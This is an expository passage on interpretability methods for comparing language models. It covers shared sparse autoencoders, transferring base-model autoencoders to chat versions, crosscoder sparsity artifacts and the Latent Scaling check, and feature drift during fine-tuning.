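Instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary for several models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for four separately trained models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the text only where all four tokenizers place a boundary.
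2. Give each model its own encoder and decoder, but number the features in the same way for all four.
3. Rescale each model's feature activations to the same overall size, add them up, and keep the features with the highest totals. Half the time, let one randomly chosen model select the features by itself.
4. Train each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's feature activations and from those of the other three.

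The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 83.1% when each model had its own autoencoder. When each model selected its 128 features for a piece of text independently, an average of 59 were the same in all four models. The median correlation between the activations of a shared feature in two models was about 0.79, which was 1.8 times as high as for separate autoencoders matched afterwards.

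Much of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards features that work for all four models, so the 0.79 doesn't measure how similar the models would look without that pressure. A more demanding test trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze their parts of it, and then trained an encoder and decoder for the fourth. These explained about 98% as much variation as an autoencoder trained on the fourth model alone. But the new encoder still learned from features selected by training on the other three models. The result therefore shows that the features translate well to a new model, but it's weaker evidence that a dictionary trained only on that model would contain the same features.

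A description of a feature in one model often applied to the others, though only about 11% of the descriptions were clear enough to pass the initial test, about the same share as for separate autoencoders. The features' effects matched less closely than their descriptions. A score for how features affect the output had an average correlation of 0.48 across pairs of models. Two models can therefore have a feature that responds to similar text but use it differently.

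None of these figures can be compared directly with the share of universal neurons. A fair comparison would measure neurons and dictionary features in the same two models, using the same text and correlation threshold, with a random baseline for each. It would also require training several autoencoders on each model, to separate differences between the models from differences between autoencoder training runs.

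### Does a base model's autoencoder work on its chat version?

To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers can use one autoencoder for both, which avoids having to match two dictionaries. In 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on a middle layer of several base models and applied them to the chat versions. To test each autoencoder, they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's autoencoder did almost as well as one trained on the chat model.

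They had to leave out fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly special tokens such as the one marking the start of a text, because their unusually large activations caused large errors. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed this for Mistral-7B. Training the chat autoencoder from scratch had taken 800 million.

Gemma v1 2B was the exception. The base model's autoencoder failed on the chat version, probably because fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount.

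Lan and colleagues, however, found that separate autoencoders for the same two Gemma models had very similar feature spaces. The similarity score was 0.84, compared with 0.008 for random pairs, and about half the pairs passed the filters. These results can both be true because a rotation affects reconstruction but not the score. If fine-tuning rotated all the features together, their relations to one another would stay the same, but the old decoder's directions would no longer match them. This is only a possible explanation, since neither experiment measured such a rotation.

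Lan and colleagues also found similar feature spaces at matching layers of Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version. Their Gemma-2 autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed. The shared seed may explain some of the similarity.

Researchers can deliberately use a shared start to keep features matched. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes stage-wise diffing, which retrains a dictionary on successive versions of a model while keeping the features in order. Researchers can then compare feature 52 across versions, just as they can with neuron 52, and measure how much its direction has changed. As with neurons, a feature could keep its index and still change its meaning.

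In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2025) followed features through a longer chain of changes. They trained a one-layer transformer on Python code and BabyLM, a small collection of English text. They then fine-tuned one copy on simple stories and another on the programming language Lua, and merged the two by moving part of the way along an arc between their weights. They used sparse autoencoders to study which features emerged, disappeared or persisted at each stage. A one-layer model is practical to study closely, but it can't show how changes accumulate from layer to layer.

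### How a crosscoder compares two models

A base model's autoencoder can miss features that exist only in the chat model. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at the same layer.
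2. Use both sets of activations to compute a single activation fⱼ for each feature j.
3. Give each feature two directions, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat), and use them to reconstruct the two models' activations from the same fⱼ.
4. Train the crosscoder to reduce both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active.
5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

If a feature helps reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues count a feature as "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and as shared if the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

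The original version encourages sparsity with an L1 penalty proportional to

Σⱼ fⱼ·( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ )

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look new.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.6 times the strength c that the crosscoder gives it in each model. For a true strength of a, training minimises

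(a − c)² + 0.6c

The best value is c = a − 0.3, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore gives the concept a strength of 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature looks new, although the base model already had the concept at almost a third of its later strength.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder could use one shared feature with a strength of 1 in each model, for a total penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. It could also use a chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature, each with a strength of 1. The total would still be 2, so using the shared feature does not lower the penalty.

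### Checking whether a chat-only feature is really new

Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes the chat direction d of a supposedly new feature and asks how much of it is present in some target y, by finding the multiple β of the feature's contribution that fits y best:

β = Σ f·(d·y) / ( ‖d‖²·Σ f² )

The sums run over tokens. In the test for complete shrinkage, y is the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the test for latent decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations, where other features may be representing the same concept. In each test, β is divided by the corresponding value for the chat model, and a ratio near 0 means that the base model has little of the feature.

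In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has a length of 0.7 and the base model's error contains the concept at a strength of 0.3, so β is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The chat error, which still includes the feature's own contribution, contains the concept at full strength, so β is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The ratio of the first β to the second is 0.3, which is the concept's relative strength in the base model. A feature counts as truly chat-specific only if this error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so this feature does not qualify.

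In a test on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them failed the check, with some error ratios as high as about 0.5. Most of the chat-only features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak ones towards zero. It also limits how many features can be active, so representing one concept with two features uses up one more of the allowed features.

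Minder and colleagues tested whether the features mattered for behaviour by adding some of them to the base model's activations at the middle layer and running the result through the rest of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Near the start of a response, the half of the selected BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by Latent Scaling identified the important ones, but ranking them by the lengths of their directions didn't.

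Adding every feature from either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses, so both crosscoders miss much of what changed. Many of the chat-only features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, so these features may partly reflect a format unfamiliar to the base model.

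Later work has adopted similar precautions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders to avoid the false differences that the L1 penalty can create. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of the dictionary for features that both models must share. It also measures the angle between each feature's vectors in the two models, because comparing only their lengths would miss a feature that is equally strong in both models but points in different directions.

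### New features, or old features on new text?

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They trained autoencoders at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied these autoencoders to the models' chat versions.

Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variation by about 5%, more than the 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the fine-tuned chat model. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The loss was very small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base models' training data already included a lot of conversation.

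Galichin and colleagues tested whether the base model's autoencoder can reconstruct the chat model's activations simply because fine-tuning hardly changes them. They looked only at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. For these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so the base model's dictionary had captured much of what was different about the chat model.

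They also compared the sets of features that were active in the two models, which had a Jaccard similarity between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model had 100 active features per token, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. A case study of how chat models decline harmful requests also pointed to existing features that had become active in new situations, although these features only partly explained the behaviour.

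The overlap is lower than it would be for typical tokens, because the researchers chose tokens where the models differed most. The comparison also lacks a baseline. If a dictionary contains several similar features, a small change in the activations could alter which of them rank in the top 100 without changing the meaning much. Adding random noise of the same size as that change to the base model's activations would show how often this happens.

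A good reconstruction doesn't rule out new concepts either. Suppose fine-tuning creates a concept whose direction lies halfway between the directions of two old features. The base autoencoder can reconstruct it by activating both features, so the test would count it as drift. Whether the chat model has learned a new concept or recombined existing ones depends partly on how one defines a new concept.

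Crosscoders can't settle the question, because they compute one activation for both models. If an old feature starts responding to a new kind of text after fine-tuning, the crosscoder may represent the new responses with a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a truly new feature. Some of their chat-only features could therefore be the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

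A base model's autoencoder gives each feature the same index in the base and fine-tuned models, so researchers could calculate same-index correlations for features as well as for neurons. If a feature's correlation were high on ordinary text but low on conversations, this would suggest that the feature has kept its old role and gained a new one.
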